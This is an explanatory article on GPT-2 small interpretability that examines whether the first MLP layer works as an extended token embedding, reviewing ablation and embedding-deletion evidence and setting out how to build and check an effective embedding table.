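# The first MLP layer of GPT-2 as an extended token embedding

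## How GPT-2 turns a token into a vector, and what its first block does to it

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI trained on web pages and described in 2019. Each model takes text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often study the smallest model, GPT-2 small. They try to work out how a network produces its outputs by examining its weights and internal values.

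GPT-2's MLP layers are feed-forward networks that process one position of the text at a time. Researchers have noticed that the first of these layers seems mostly to re-encode the token (the word or piece of a word) at its own position, and that later layers often pick up the token's identity from the re-encoded version. Analysts therefore treat the first MLP layer as an extension of the model's embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. They replace that table with a second one, the *effective embedding*, which holds one vector per token computed through the first MLP. What happens to a token in the model's first few steps explains why this second table is useful and how it could mislead.

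A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens using byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours, so that a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. A space is part of the token that follows it. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, for example, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. These are separate vocabulary entries, so any similarity between them has to come from the vectors the model learned for them.

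GPT-2 builds its starting vector at each position by adding a token embedding and a position embedding. The token embedding matrix W_E holds 768 numbers for each token, and the position embedding matrix W_pos holds 768 numbers for each of the 1,024 positions in the longest text the model can take. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative, so a token's original embedding is normally still present ten layers later, summed with everything other layers have written since.

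The unembedding matrix W_U turns the model's final vector into 50,257 scores, called logits, and a softmax turns those into probabilities. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that W_U is the transpose of W_E, so the same 768 numbers represent " Hello" as an input and as a prediction. This may be part of the reason the model re-encodes its tokens so early.

The 12 blocks between the two ends each consist of an attention layer followed by an MLP. Each attention layer has 12 heads, which are the only components that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier ones, then adds to the stream a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. An MLP uses only the vector at its own position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, passes each value through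 GELU (a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get 768 numbers again. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, sets the default number of neurons in each MLP to four times the number of dimensions in the stream, which is 3,072 for GPT-2 small.

The remaining ingredient is LayerNorm, a rescaling step. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it is

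```
LN(z) = ((z − μ(z)) / σ(z)) ⊙ γ + β
```

where μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own 768 coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Radford and colleagues moved this step to the input of each attention layer and each MLP, and added one more before the unembedding. The stream itself therefore stays unnormalised, and each layer reads a normalised copy. An analyst can fold γ and β into the weights of the layer that comes next, and can treat the subtraction of the mean as one more matrix. That leaves the division by σ, which is awkward because σ depends on the entire vector. It is apparently not essential to what the model can do: *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing every LayerNorm from each GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, at a cost of only 0.03 in cross-entropy loss for the largest,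 GPT-2 XL. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and anyone who wants to explain the GPT-2 that OpenAI released still has to deal with σ.

### The first block, written out

Interpretability researchers count layers from zero, so the first block consists of attention 0 and MLP0. For token t at position i, the block computes

```
x   = W_E[t] + W_pos[i]
x'  = x  + Attn0(LN(x))
x'' = x' + MLP0(LN(x'))
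```

The second line is shorthand, since Attn0 takes in the normalised vectors at position i and at every position before it. The third line involves position i alone. If a stands for whatever attention 0 adds at position i, then MLP0 receives

```
LN( W_E[t] + W_pos[i] + a )
```

Because of W_pos[i] and a, the same token can produce different outputs from MLP0. Without these terms, the output would be an exact function of the token, and no experiment would be needed to show it.

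Position enters the sum directly, so " bank" as the fifth token and " bank" as the five-hundredth give MLP0 different inputs even if attention 0 contributes the same vector both times. Context enters through the term a, which depends on the earlier tokens. But a head in attention 0 can also give part of its weight to its own position, and the vector it fetches from there depends only on t and i. A large contribution from attention 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution from the context.

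Less obviously, the context can alter MLP0's response to a token through σ, even when attention 0 writes only in directions that the token's embedding does not use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token's embedding has a variance of 1 across its coordinates, and that position and attention together add 0.25, uncorrelated with it. Then σ is the square root of 1.25, about 1.12, and the token's share of the vector reaches MLP0 at 89 per cent of its original size. If attention 0 writes a much larger vector in another sentence, so that the added variance is 3, σ is 2 and the token's share arrives at half size. Its direction has not changed, but GELU is nonlinear, so halving the input to a neuron does not just halve the output. Position also affects σ. The position vector for the first place in a text is much larger than the others, so the share of a token there is smaller when it reaches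 MLP0.

The equations cannot settle how much any of this matters in practice. They only show where variation could come from.

### Why a head needs a vector for every token

The motivation for a table of token vectors comes from a way of analyzing attention heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two things that can be studied separately. First, it determines what to write when it attends to a position, by multiplying the vector there by a matrix W_OV, the product of the head's value and output weights. Second, it determines how strongly to attend to each position. The score between a destination vector x_i, at the position the head attends from, and a source vector x_j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK combines the query and key weights. The model also divides this score by a constant before the softmax. Both matrices are 768 by 768.

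Looking at the entries of W_OV is not much help. The axes of the residual stream have no agreed meaning, and one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices out until both ends are tokens:

```
OV circuit:  W_U W_OV W_E
QK circuit:  W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E
```

(Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their primer gives the OV product in the reverse order, W_E W_OV W_U.) Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which is about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. An entry of the OV circuit is how much full attention to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. An entry of the QK circuit is the score with which one token attends back to another.

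In Elhage and colleagues' example "keep … in mind", the QK circuit determines whether "in" attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit determines whether attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely. A table like this can also expose a model's mistakes. A head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay", because what it writes depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in small models. A head whose OV circuit has large values on the diagonal copies tokens, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to recur.

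All of this requires an input matrix with one vector per token. Elhage and colleagues used W_E, which was plainly right for their simplest case, a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs. The heads in that model read the embeddings straight from the residual stream, with only position information added. Once they added a second attention layer, they also had to include what the first layer's heads had written to the stream.

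In GPT-2 small, by contrast, ten attention layers and ten MLPs have added to the residual stream before L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, both counted from zero) reads it. Using W_E to analyze that head's circuits assumes that the head still reads what W_E wrote. If it reads what MLP0 wrote instead, the analyst has multiplied the head's weights by the wrong vectors, and a head that copies names may appear to do nothing in particular.

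Experiments to determine which vectors a head reads often use two tools. The first is *mean ablation*, in which researchers replace a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred this to setting the output to zero, which gave them noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the average as a constant offset. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so applying it to MLP0 with varied text as the reference set removes the information about which token is present but keeps the part of the output that all tokens share.

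The *logit lens* applies the unembedding W_U to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, usually after passing it through the final LayerNorm. This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. Ferrando and colleagues credit the method to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) and caution that it yields implausible predictions in some models.

### Two claims inside one

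Calling MLP0 an extended embedding implies two claims. The first, *token dependence*, is that MLP0's output depends mostly on the current token and little on context. The second, *replacement*, is that later layers read the token's identity from MLP0's output instead of from W_E. The residual stream at layer 1 contains both W_E[t] and MLP0's output, so either claim could be true without the other.

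In a first hypothetical model, MLP0 only stores common word pairs. For the token " Barack", it writes the same vector in every sentence, and that vector raises the final logit of " Obama". Later heads don't use this vector. They identify the token at a position by reading W_E[t], which is still in the residual stream. Token dependence therefore holds perfectly, but replacement fails. A table of MLP0's output for each token would be accurate but useless for interpreting the heads. Mean-ablating MLP0 would still damage this model's predictions by removing the word pairs, so a large drop in performance is not in itself evidence for replacement.

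In another hypothetical model, attention 0 passes the preceding token to MLP0, which writes one vector for " bank" after " river" and a very different one after " savings". Every later head reads these vectors and none uses W_E, so deleting the original embedding from the stream after the first block would change nothing. Replacement therefore holds, but token dependence fails because no single row can stand for " bank". A row computed from " bank" alone might match neither of the vectors the heads read, and the average of the two could be just as unlike them.

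Both claims can also be partly true. MLP0's output may be steadier for some tokens than for others, and one head may read it while another head in the same layer reads W_E or the output of a middle layer. It is therefore useful to ask how far each claim holds in GPT-2 small, and for which tokens and heads.

If both hold well enough, the analyst can turn MLP0 into a table. MLP0 is a nonlinear function with 3,072 neurons, so in general it can't be multiplied out the way W_OV can, but a function that depends only on the token has just 50,257 possible inputs, and the analyst can evaluate it on each one. The most common version, MLP0(W_E), does this with attention 0 left out. The result is a matrix the same size as W_E, about 39 million numbers, which replaces W_E in the OV and QK circuits and removes the nonlinearity from the calculation. The analyst can then work out from the weights alone what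 L10H7 would write for any token, including tokens too rare to appear in any reasonable sample of text. When tracing a circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular behaviour, the analyst can also treat MLP0 as part of the input instead of explaining it as a step in the computation.

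## Testing whether the first MLP carries the token's identity

Token dependence and replacement need different experiments. Two published tests mainly address replacement. One knocks out a single MLP at a time, and the other deletes the token embedding from the residual stream after MLP0 has read it. Testing token dependence requires measuring how much MLP0's output changes when the context changes but the token stays the same. There is less published evidence on this.

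### Knocking out one MLP at a time

The simplest test is to remove each MLP in turn and see which removals matter. Wang and colleagues did this while studying indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Their score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one.

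Their knockouts were mean ablations. They replaced each component's output with its average over sentences from the same template, but with three unrelated names in place of the original two. At the position of a name, this average keeps the information that a name fills that grammatical role, but not which name it is or whether it has already appeared.

The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP except the first. Knocking out MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. MLP0's early position alone doesn't explain this, because removing MLP1, which has almost as many layers after it, had little effect.

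Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made a broader claim in an online discussion. He wrote, with "medium confidence", that attention 0 in GPT-2 isn't used for much and that MLP0 contains most of the information about which token is at each position. As evidence, he said that ablating MLP0 destroys the model's performance while ablating other MLPs doesn't. He gave no figures and had not checked whether this held for other model sizes.

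The damage is some evidence for replacement. Knocking out MLP0 leaves W_E[t] in the residual stream, so if later layers could get the names from there, the model should still have been able to do the task. But the reversed sign suggests that replacement is incomplete. The names are random, so a model with no information about which names were in the sentence would have an average logit difference of about zero. A consistent preference for the repeated name means some information about the names still reaches the output without passing through MLP0.

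A knockout removes everything that varies across the reference set, whether it comes from the token or from the context, so the damage is not evidence for token dependence. In this task, context does enter the first block. Wang and colleagues found that two heads in attention 0, L0H1 and L0H10, help detect repeated names by attending from the second "John" back to the first. MLP0 receives what these heads write, so its output at the second "John" could carry both the name and the fact that it is a repeat. The knockout removes both, so it could ruin performance on the task even if MLP0's main function were to mark repeated names.

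The contrast between MLP0 and the other MLPs is also less sharp than it appears from the single knockouts. When Wang and colleagues removed all eleven later MLPs together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, about the same as when they removed MLP0 alone. The later MLPs may be able to compensate for each other's removal, as attention heads in the same circuit can. When the researchers knocked out the three heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. So a harmless knockout shows that the model can do without a component, but the component may still contribute when the model is intact.

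### Deleting the embedding after the first block

A more direct test of replacement is to let the first block run normally and then remove the original embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, a study of L10H7, report this experiment and credit the finding to Ryan Greenblatt. In the notation used earlier, with a for the output of attention 0, the residual stream before and after the deletion is

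```
normal:   W_E[t] + W_pos[i] + a + MLP0(LN(W_E[t] + W_pos[i] + a))
deleted:           W_pos[i] + a + MLP0(LN(W_E[t] + W_pos[i] + a))
```

Attention 0 and MLP0 have already read the embedding at this point, so their outputs are unchanged. Every layer from layer 1 onwards no longer receives the embedding.

McDougall and colleagues measured the average cross-entropy loss over the first 1,024 positions of each of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The loss was 3.047 for the normal model and 3.044 after the deletion, so over roughly three million predictions the model did very slightly better without its token embeddings. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from about 21.05 to 20.99.

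This is evidence against later layers relying heavily on W_E. Together with the knockouts, it makes a good case that MLP0's output replaces the original embedding. Removing the names from MLP0's output ruins performance on a task that depends on names, while removing the original embedding from the stream barely hurts performance on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues give the embedding-removal result as their reason for extending the embedding to include MLP0.

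However, the deletion removes W_E from what the later layers read and also removes the direct path from the embedding to the output. Anything in the residual stream at the end contributes to the logits, so W_E[t] contributes W_U W_E[t] (ignoring the final LayerNorm). Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, the entries of W_U W_E[t] are the dot products of the token's embedding with every embedding in the vocabulary, including its own. McDougall and colleagues point out that the diagonal of W_U W_E is therefore large, which amounts to predicting that the current token will come next. Another participant in the discussion with Nanda reported that applying the logit lens to GPT-2's raw embeddings almost always gives the input token as the top prediction.

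Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so removing this prediction might lower the loss and hide an increase caused by depriving later layers of W_E. Suppose that losing W_E in the later layers raised the loss by 0.020 and losing the direct path lowered it by 0.023 (both numbers are invented). The net change would be the observed −0.003, even though later layers made some use of W_E. However, the trained model has presumably learned to offset the direct path, in which case removing it would bring little benefit. One of McDougall and colleagues' speculative explanations for heads like L10H7, which lower the logits of tokens they attend to, is that they form to suppress this kind of repetition.

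One could separate the two effects by subtracting W_E only from the inputs of the later attention layers and MLPs, and then, in a second test, only from the vector that goes to the unembedding. The published losses are for both changes together.

An average loss can also stay the same while many individual predictions change. Elsewhere in their study, McDougall and colleagues replaced L10H7 with a simplified version of itself, which recovered 82 per cent of the head's effect on average loss. The figure was 45 per cent when they instead counted the absolute change in loss at each prediction, so that improvements could not cancel out deteriorations. A stricter version of the deletion test would compare the model's full output distributions with and without W_E, for example by their KL divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. An average over all text can also hide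 the effect on a single head, such as L1H5, which appears to depend on W_E as well as MLP0's output.

Attention 0 may also substitute for W_E. The deletion leaves its output in place, and a head that attends to its own position can copy the token's identity into that output. L0H10 may do some of this, since Wang and colleagues observed that it attends strongly to the current token in ordinary text. The deletion by itself shows only that something in the first block's output can stand in for W_E. The knockouts are the reason to think that most of that substitute comes from MLP0.

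None of this measures token dependence. The hypothetical model with different vectors for " bank" after " river" and after " savings" would pass the deletion test perfectly, because the deletion removes no context from MLP0's output.

### Measuring how much the token explains

Token dependence is a claim about variance, so the natural test is to calculate what share of the variance in MLP0's output the token accounts for. One runs the model on a large sample of text and records MLP0's output vector m at each position, along with the token t there. Let m̄ be the average of all the vectors and m̄_t the average over the positions where the token is t. The share is

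```
share = 1 − E‖m − m̄_t‖² / E‖m − m̄‖²
```

where E is an average over positions and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. If MLP0's output were an exact function of the token, every vector would equal its token's average and the share would be 1. If the tokens all had the same average output, the share would be 0.

To see how this works, suppose that MLP0's output had two coordinates instead of 768 and that the sample contained two tokens, each occurring twice:

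| Token | First occurrence | Second occurrence | Token's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| " bank" | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| " tree" | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) |

The overall average is (0, 0), and each vector's squared distance from it is 9 + 1 = 10. Each vector's squared distance from its own token's average is 1. The token therefore explains 1 − 1/10, or 90 per cent, of the variance. If the second coordinates were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the squared distances would be 18 and 9, and the token would explain only half the variance.

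Among all tables with one vector per token, the table of averages m̄_t has the smallest mean squared error. The share is therefore an upper limit on how well any such table can do by this standard, including the effective embedding MLP0(W_E), which is computed without using real text.

Several details of the calculation can change the answer:

- A token that occurs only once always equals its own average, so it seems to be perfectly explained. With two occurrences, the measured variance around the average is, in expectation, half the true variance. To avoid this, one can calculate the averages on one half of the text and the errors on the other half.
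- If the large position vector at the start of a text gives MLP0 an unusual output there, it will add variance that has little to do with ordinary tokens, so it is best to report the first position separately.
- An average over positions gives common tokens like " the" far more weight than rare ones. An average over the vocabulary treats them equally, and the two could differ substantially.

Nobody appears to have published this share for MLP0 in GPT-2 small. The closest work measures individual neurons or the whole residual stream.

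Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a similar formula for single neurons. They split positions into two groups according to a yes-or-no property, such as whether the current token contains a digit, and calculated how much the split reduced the variance of a neuron's activation:

```
1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)
```

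Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the property and β is the fraction of positions that have it. The share defined above extends this from two groups to one group per token and from a single activation to a whole vector.

The most common kind of neuron Gurnee and colleagues found was the unigram neuron, which responds to one word or word fragment and is otherwise mostly inactive. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers, whereas neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. Some unigram neurons responded differently to variants of the same word, such as " on" with a leading space and "on" without one. The researchers concluded that the token embeddings may lack some of the relevant information about tokens, and that the model uses neurons to create an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

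This evidence fits token dependence well, but it covers only a small part of the layer. Gurnee and colleagues classified only neurons with a close counterpart in models trained from other random seeds, which were 4.16 per cent of the neurons in their version of GPT-2 small. Those neurons tend to be unusually easy to interpret, and the other 96 per cent may be much less dependent on single tokens. They also found neurons in layers 0 to 2 whose activation depends on position in the text rather than on the token. They studied retrained copies of GPT-2, so the numbers may not hold exactly for the weights OpenAI released.

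### Evidence from the residual stream

A well-known result in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) seems to contradict token dependence. In every layer of GPT-2, a static embedding could explain, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors. If that were the share defined above, the effective embedding would be a very poor approximation.

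Ethayarajh's score differs from the share of variance that the token explains. For each word, he collected the vectors from its occurrences and calculated the share of their total squared length that lies along the single best-fitting direction. He then subtracted the same figure for a random sample of words, because GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated words have a lot in common. In the example with " bank" and " tree", 18 of the 20 units of squared length in the " bank" vectors lie along the first coordinate, which is 90 per cent. For all four vectors together it is 36 of 40, also 90 per cent, so the adjusted score is zero even though the token explains 90 per cent of the variance. The two tokens differ along the same line that each token's vectors share, so the subtraction removes that line's whole contribution.

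Ethayarajh also measured each layer's complete output, which includes what earlier layers added, so even the same formula would not have isolated MLP0. Other results in his paper are easier to reconcile with the extended embedding. A word's vectors in different contexts were more similar to each other than to those of other words, and this similarity fell in higher layers. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most context-dependent vectors. If that is also true of MLP0's output, the share will be lower when one averages over positions than when one weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

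More recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of the directions in one public set for GPT-2 small mostly served to reconstruct common single tokens. To free those directions for other uses, they added a table with one vector per token:

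```
rebuilt vector = W_dec f(a) + b_dec + W_lookup[t]
```

Here, a is the residual-stream vector at a given layer, f(a) holds the strengths of the dictionary directions in W_dec, and b_dec is a constant. Dooms and Wilhelm initialized each token's row of W_lookup from the model's activation for that token with only a beginning-of-sequence token before it, then let training adjust the row. At layer 8, autoencoders with the table rebuilt the vectors as accurately as ordinary autoencoders with about 25 per cent fewer active directions. The table helped at every layer they tried, from 5 to 11.

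A token-specific component therefore remains a large part of GPT-2's residual stream well past the first block. Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the vectors at the ends of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own. In every model and layer they checked, the closest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's final token or a near-identical variant more than 20 per cent of the time. With some 50,000 tokens to choose from, matches this frequent can't be chance, though in a large share of cases some other token was closer. This result is more informative than a high cosine similarity, since Ethayarajh found that even random words in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6.

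These results do not measure MLP0 either. The residual stream contains W_E[t], attention 0's output and everything the later layers add, so a strong token component in layer 8 cannot be attributed to a particular layer. A longer write-up, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, suggests that the lookup table could serve as an "intermediate embedding table" for circuit analysis, but leaves autoencoders trained on MLPs outside its scope.

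*Tokenized SAEs* notes that vectors computed from only the last few tokens closely resemble the real ones but do not give the model a similar loss. The same caution applies to the variance test. Even if the token explained 95 per cent of the variance in MLP0's output, later heads might depend on the other 5 per cent, for instance to tell a river bank from a savings bank. One can check this by replacing MLP0's output at every position with the average output for that token, m̄_t, and measuring the loss. If the loss barely changes, the context-dependent part of MLP0's output matters little to the model's average performance, whatever its share of the variance.

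## Building the effective embedding table

An analyst can compute the most common effective embedding, MLP0(W_E), from GPT-2's weights alone in a few lines of code. The analyst has to choose what to leave out of MLP0's input, what to add to its output and what norm to give each row. Some of these choices change which tokens a head appears to respond to.

### From the weights to a table

The first step is to fold LayerNorm's γ and β into MLP0's weights. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library for inspecting language models, describes this procedure.

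Write vectors as rows, so that matrices multiply on the right. Let W_in and b_in be the weights and bias that produce MLP0's 3,072 neuron values, and let W_out and b_out be the ones that turn the neurons' outputs back into 768 numbers. If n(z) is the vector z after centring and division by σ, the neurons receive

```
(n(z) ⊙ γ + β) W_in + b_in
```

Multiplying coordinate k by γ[k] has the same effect as multiplying row k of W_in by γ[k], and β W_in is a constant. The folded weights are therefore

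```
W_in'[k, :] = γ[k] · W_in[k, :]
b_in'       = b_in + β W_in
```

Centring can go too. Every layer subtracts the mean when it reads the residual stream, so the mean never matters, and the analyst can subtract it in advance from each row of W_E, from each row of W_out and from b_out. (The same goes for W_pos and attention 0, if they are to be included.) For a vector with zero mean, σ is the vector's length divided by √768, which leaves

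```
n(z) = √768 · z / ‖z‖
```

The output vector always has length 27.7, regardless of the input. TransformerLens applies both simplifications by default when it loads a model, and McDougall and colleagues ran all their experiments with its weight processing switched on. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) similarly combines the LayerNorm and attention weights of attention 0 into single linear transformations that are mathematically equivalent to the original.

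Code that folds in γ and β shouldn't apply them again. A LayerNorm formula taken from a paper also needs its constant checked. Wang and colleagues, for example, divide the centred vector by its length rather than its standard deviation, then apply a learned linear transformation. That works as long as the transformation absorbs the missing factor of √768. Combining their formula with the γ in OpenAI's released weights would make the input to MLP0 27.7 times too small, and the biases would largely determine which neurons were active. Folding also makes W_U absorb the γ of the final LayerNorm, so in the processed model W_U is no longer exactly the transpose of W_E, and code shouldn't swap one for the other.

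With the folded weights, the rest of the computation is

```
X[t] = √768 · W_E[t] / ‖W_E[t]‖       50,257 × 768
H    = GELU(X W_in' + b_in')          50,257 × 3,072
M    = H W_out + b_out                50,257 × 768
```

M is MLP0(W_E). The intermediate matrix H has about 154 million entries, or 0.6 gigabytes in single precision, so on a small machine it makes sense to process a few thousand tokens at a time.

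The calculation should include both biases. The input bias b_in' shifts each neuron's input to the GELU, so leaving it out can switch neurons on or off. The output bias b_out adds the same vector to every row. This doesn't change the order of the tokens along any one direction, but it changes the rows' lengths, which affects the results if the analyst normalises the rows.

The result is worth checking against the model. TransformerLens has hook points, which let a researcher read or overwrite internal values while the model runs. When the position embedding and attention 0's output are set to zero, MLP0's output for a token should match that token's row of M up to rounding error.

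The last step is to prepare the rows for the attention head, which reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The head's LayerNorm has its own γ and β, which the analyst folds into the head's weights as before. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues rescaled each query and key input to length √768 to imitate the normalisation.

In the OV circuit, this rescaling multiplies all the logits a source token produces by the same positive number. This doesn't change the order of the tokens that the head promotes or suppresses most, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. Rescaling matters more in the QK circuit, where the analyst compares scores across source tokens. If two tokens' rows point the same way but one is twice as long, its score is twice the other's before rescaling and equal to it afterwards.

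Rescaling to the full √768 treats the row as the only thing in the stream, which is no longer true by layer 10. In an invented example, the stream has length 100 and MLP0's output contributes a part of length 40. After normalisation, that part has length 11.1, not 27.7. A difference of 5 between two attention scores in the idealised calculation would then be a difference of 2 in the model. Since the softmax exponentiates scores, the favoured token would get about 7 times the other's attention instead of 148 times. The idealised calculation therefore ranks the two tokens correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference in attention. An analyst who needs realistic attention weights can record σ at the head's own layer on ordinary text, using the separate hook point the library provides, and divide by that.

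### What leaving out position does to the scale

MLP0(W_E) normalises the token embedding alone, but the running model adds the position vector before normalising. Beyond about the hundredth position, GPT-2 small's position vectors have a length of roughly 3.35. They are nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, so one can estimate the length of the sum with Pythagoras' theorem.

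Take a token whose embedding has length 4. Without position, LayerNorm multiplies the embedding by 27.7/4, or 6.93, and it reaches MLP0 with length 27.7. With position, and still without attention 0,

```
‖W_E[t] + W_pos[i]‖ ≈ √(4² + 3.35²) = √27.2 ≈ 5.22
```

so the multiplier falls to 27.7/5.22, or 5.31. The token's part of the vector now has length 21.2, which is 77 per cent of what the table assumes, and the position vector contributes a perpendicular part of length 17.8. (Including the cosine of 0.05 raises the combined length to 5.34 and lowers the figure to 75 per cent.)

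Because GELU is nonlinear, reducing the token's contribution by 23 per cent can change which neurons are active. Suppose a neuron gets 2.0 from the token at full size and has a bias of −1.7. In the table's version, its input is 0.3 and its output is about 0.19. At 77 per cent, the token supplies only 1.54, so the input is −0.16 and the output is about −0.07. The neuron therefore contributes to the token's row in the table, but contributes slightly in the opposite direction in the model. This comparison leaves out anything the position vector itself adds to the neuron's input.

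Leaving out position also exaggerates short embeddings more than long ones. An embedding of length 3 keeps 67 per cent of its size once position is included, and one of length 5 keeps 83 per cent.

One repair is to use the right denominator without adding any position:

```
X[t] = √768 · W_E[t] / √(‖W_E[t]‖² + 3.35²)
```

This fixes the token's scale but ignores the position vector's effect on individual neurons. To include that effect, one can add the real W_pos[i] for a few positions, run MLP0 on each sum and average the outputs. Averaging the position vectors first would restore only part of the missing length, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, making their average shorter than 3.35.

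The beginning-of-sequence token needs its own row. At the start of a text, it has no earlier tokens to attend to and always gets the same unusually large position vector, so MLP0's output there is always exactly the same. The analyst can run the model once and store that exact output instead of an approximation that omits the largest term. This row is useful because heads often attend to the first position when no other position is relevant.

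Attention 0 probably changes the scale much more than position does. On real text, the scale factor of the LayerNorm before MLP0 appears to stay near 1.2. If LayerNorm multiplies its input by this factor, the input has a length of about 23. If the factor is the σ that LayerNorm divides by, the length is about 33. Both lengths are several times 5.2, the length of the summed token and position embeddings in the example, so most of the length must come from attention 0. The token embedding that MLP0(W_E) feeds in would then be roughly six to eight times as large as the one that reaches MLP0 directly in the running model.

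That doesn't make the table wrong by the same factor, because part of what attention 0 writes may be a constant or another copy of the current token. There are two ways to put such parts back while keeping one row per token. The first is to mean-ablate attention 0 instead of removing it. The analyst adds its average output to every embedding before normalising, which restores any constant part. The second is to make every head in attention 0 attend only to its own position. Since the attention weight is then 1, the head's output is just a linear function of the normalised embedding, and the input to MLP0 becomes

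```
W_E[t] + Σ_h n(W_E[t]) W_OV^h + c
```

where W_OV^h is the OV matrix of head h, written here for row vectors with the LayerNorm weights folded in, and c collects the biases. This is still a function of the token alone, but it assumes that all twelve heads attend to themselves, which they don't. McDougall and colleagues define their table as having "no leakage from other tokens in the prompt, as the attention is ablated". Two people could follow that description and still build different tables, one with zeros in place of attention 0 and one with its average output. Anyone reporting results from such a table should therefore say which they used.

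### What to include in a row

The choices so far concern MLP0's input. The analyst also has to decide whether a row should contain only MLP0's output or more of the stream that the later head reads. Five constructions cover most of the possibilities:

| Construction | W_E | Position | Attention 0 | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0(W_E) | Only as input to MLP0 | Out | Out | Out |
| MLP0(W_E) + W_E | In | Out | Out | Out |
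| Residual stream after the first block, on real prompts | In | In | In, including context | Out |
| Context-free residual state before the head's layer | In | In | In, from the token itself and the beginning-of-sequence token | In, with the same restriction on attention |
| MLP0's output averaged over many contexts | Only as input to MLP0 | Averaged | Averaged | Out |

**MLP0(W_E)** takes the least compute and isolates a single component, so if a head responds to the rows of this table, it is responding to something MLP0 writes. The main reason for leaving W_E out is the deletion experiment. Another is that GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. McDougall and colleagues used the rows of the unembedding as queries for L10H7. If the keys had contained W_E, a high score between a token and itself could have come partly from comparing two nearly identical vectors.

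**MLP0(W_E) + W_E** is closer to what the residual stream contains. A head's weights multiply the whole vector at a position, so the head cannot read MLP0's output without also reading the embedding. Saying that a head "reads MLP0 instead of W_E" can only mean that W_E has little effect in the directions the head uses. The two tables agree in that case, but otherwise the sum is the better guide. L1H5, a head that attends to words related to the current one, supports using the sum, because mean-ablating either W_E or MLP0 disrupts its behaviour.

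The sum also accounts for the possibility that MLP0 writes part of a token's embedding with a negative sign to clear it from the stream. MLP0(W_E) alone would then contain a component that the real stream lacks, because the original embedding cancels it. The deletion experiment makes large-scale cancellation unlikely. If MLP0 were cancelling much of W_E, deleting W_E would leave the negative copy uncancelled, and the loss should rise.

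How far the two tables differ depends partly on the length of W_E[t] relative to M[t]. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as a row turns the row by less than six degrees. But a head can be very sensitive to a short vector, so comparing lengths or cosine similarities isn't enough. A better check is to take a direction r that the head uses and compare how much r · W_E[t] and r · M[t] vary across tokens. If r · W_E[t] varies far less, it hardly matters for that direction whether W_E is in the table.

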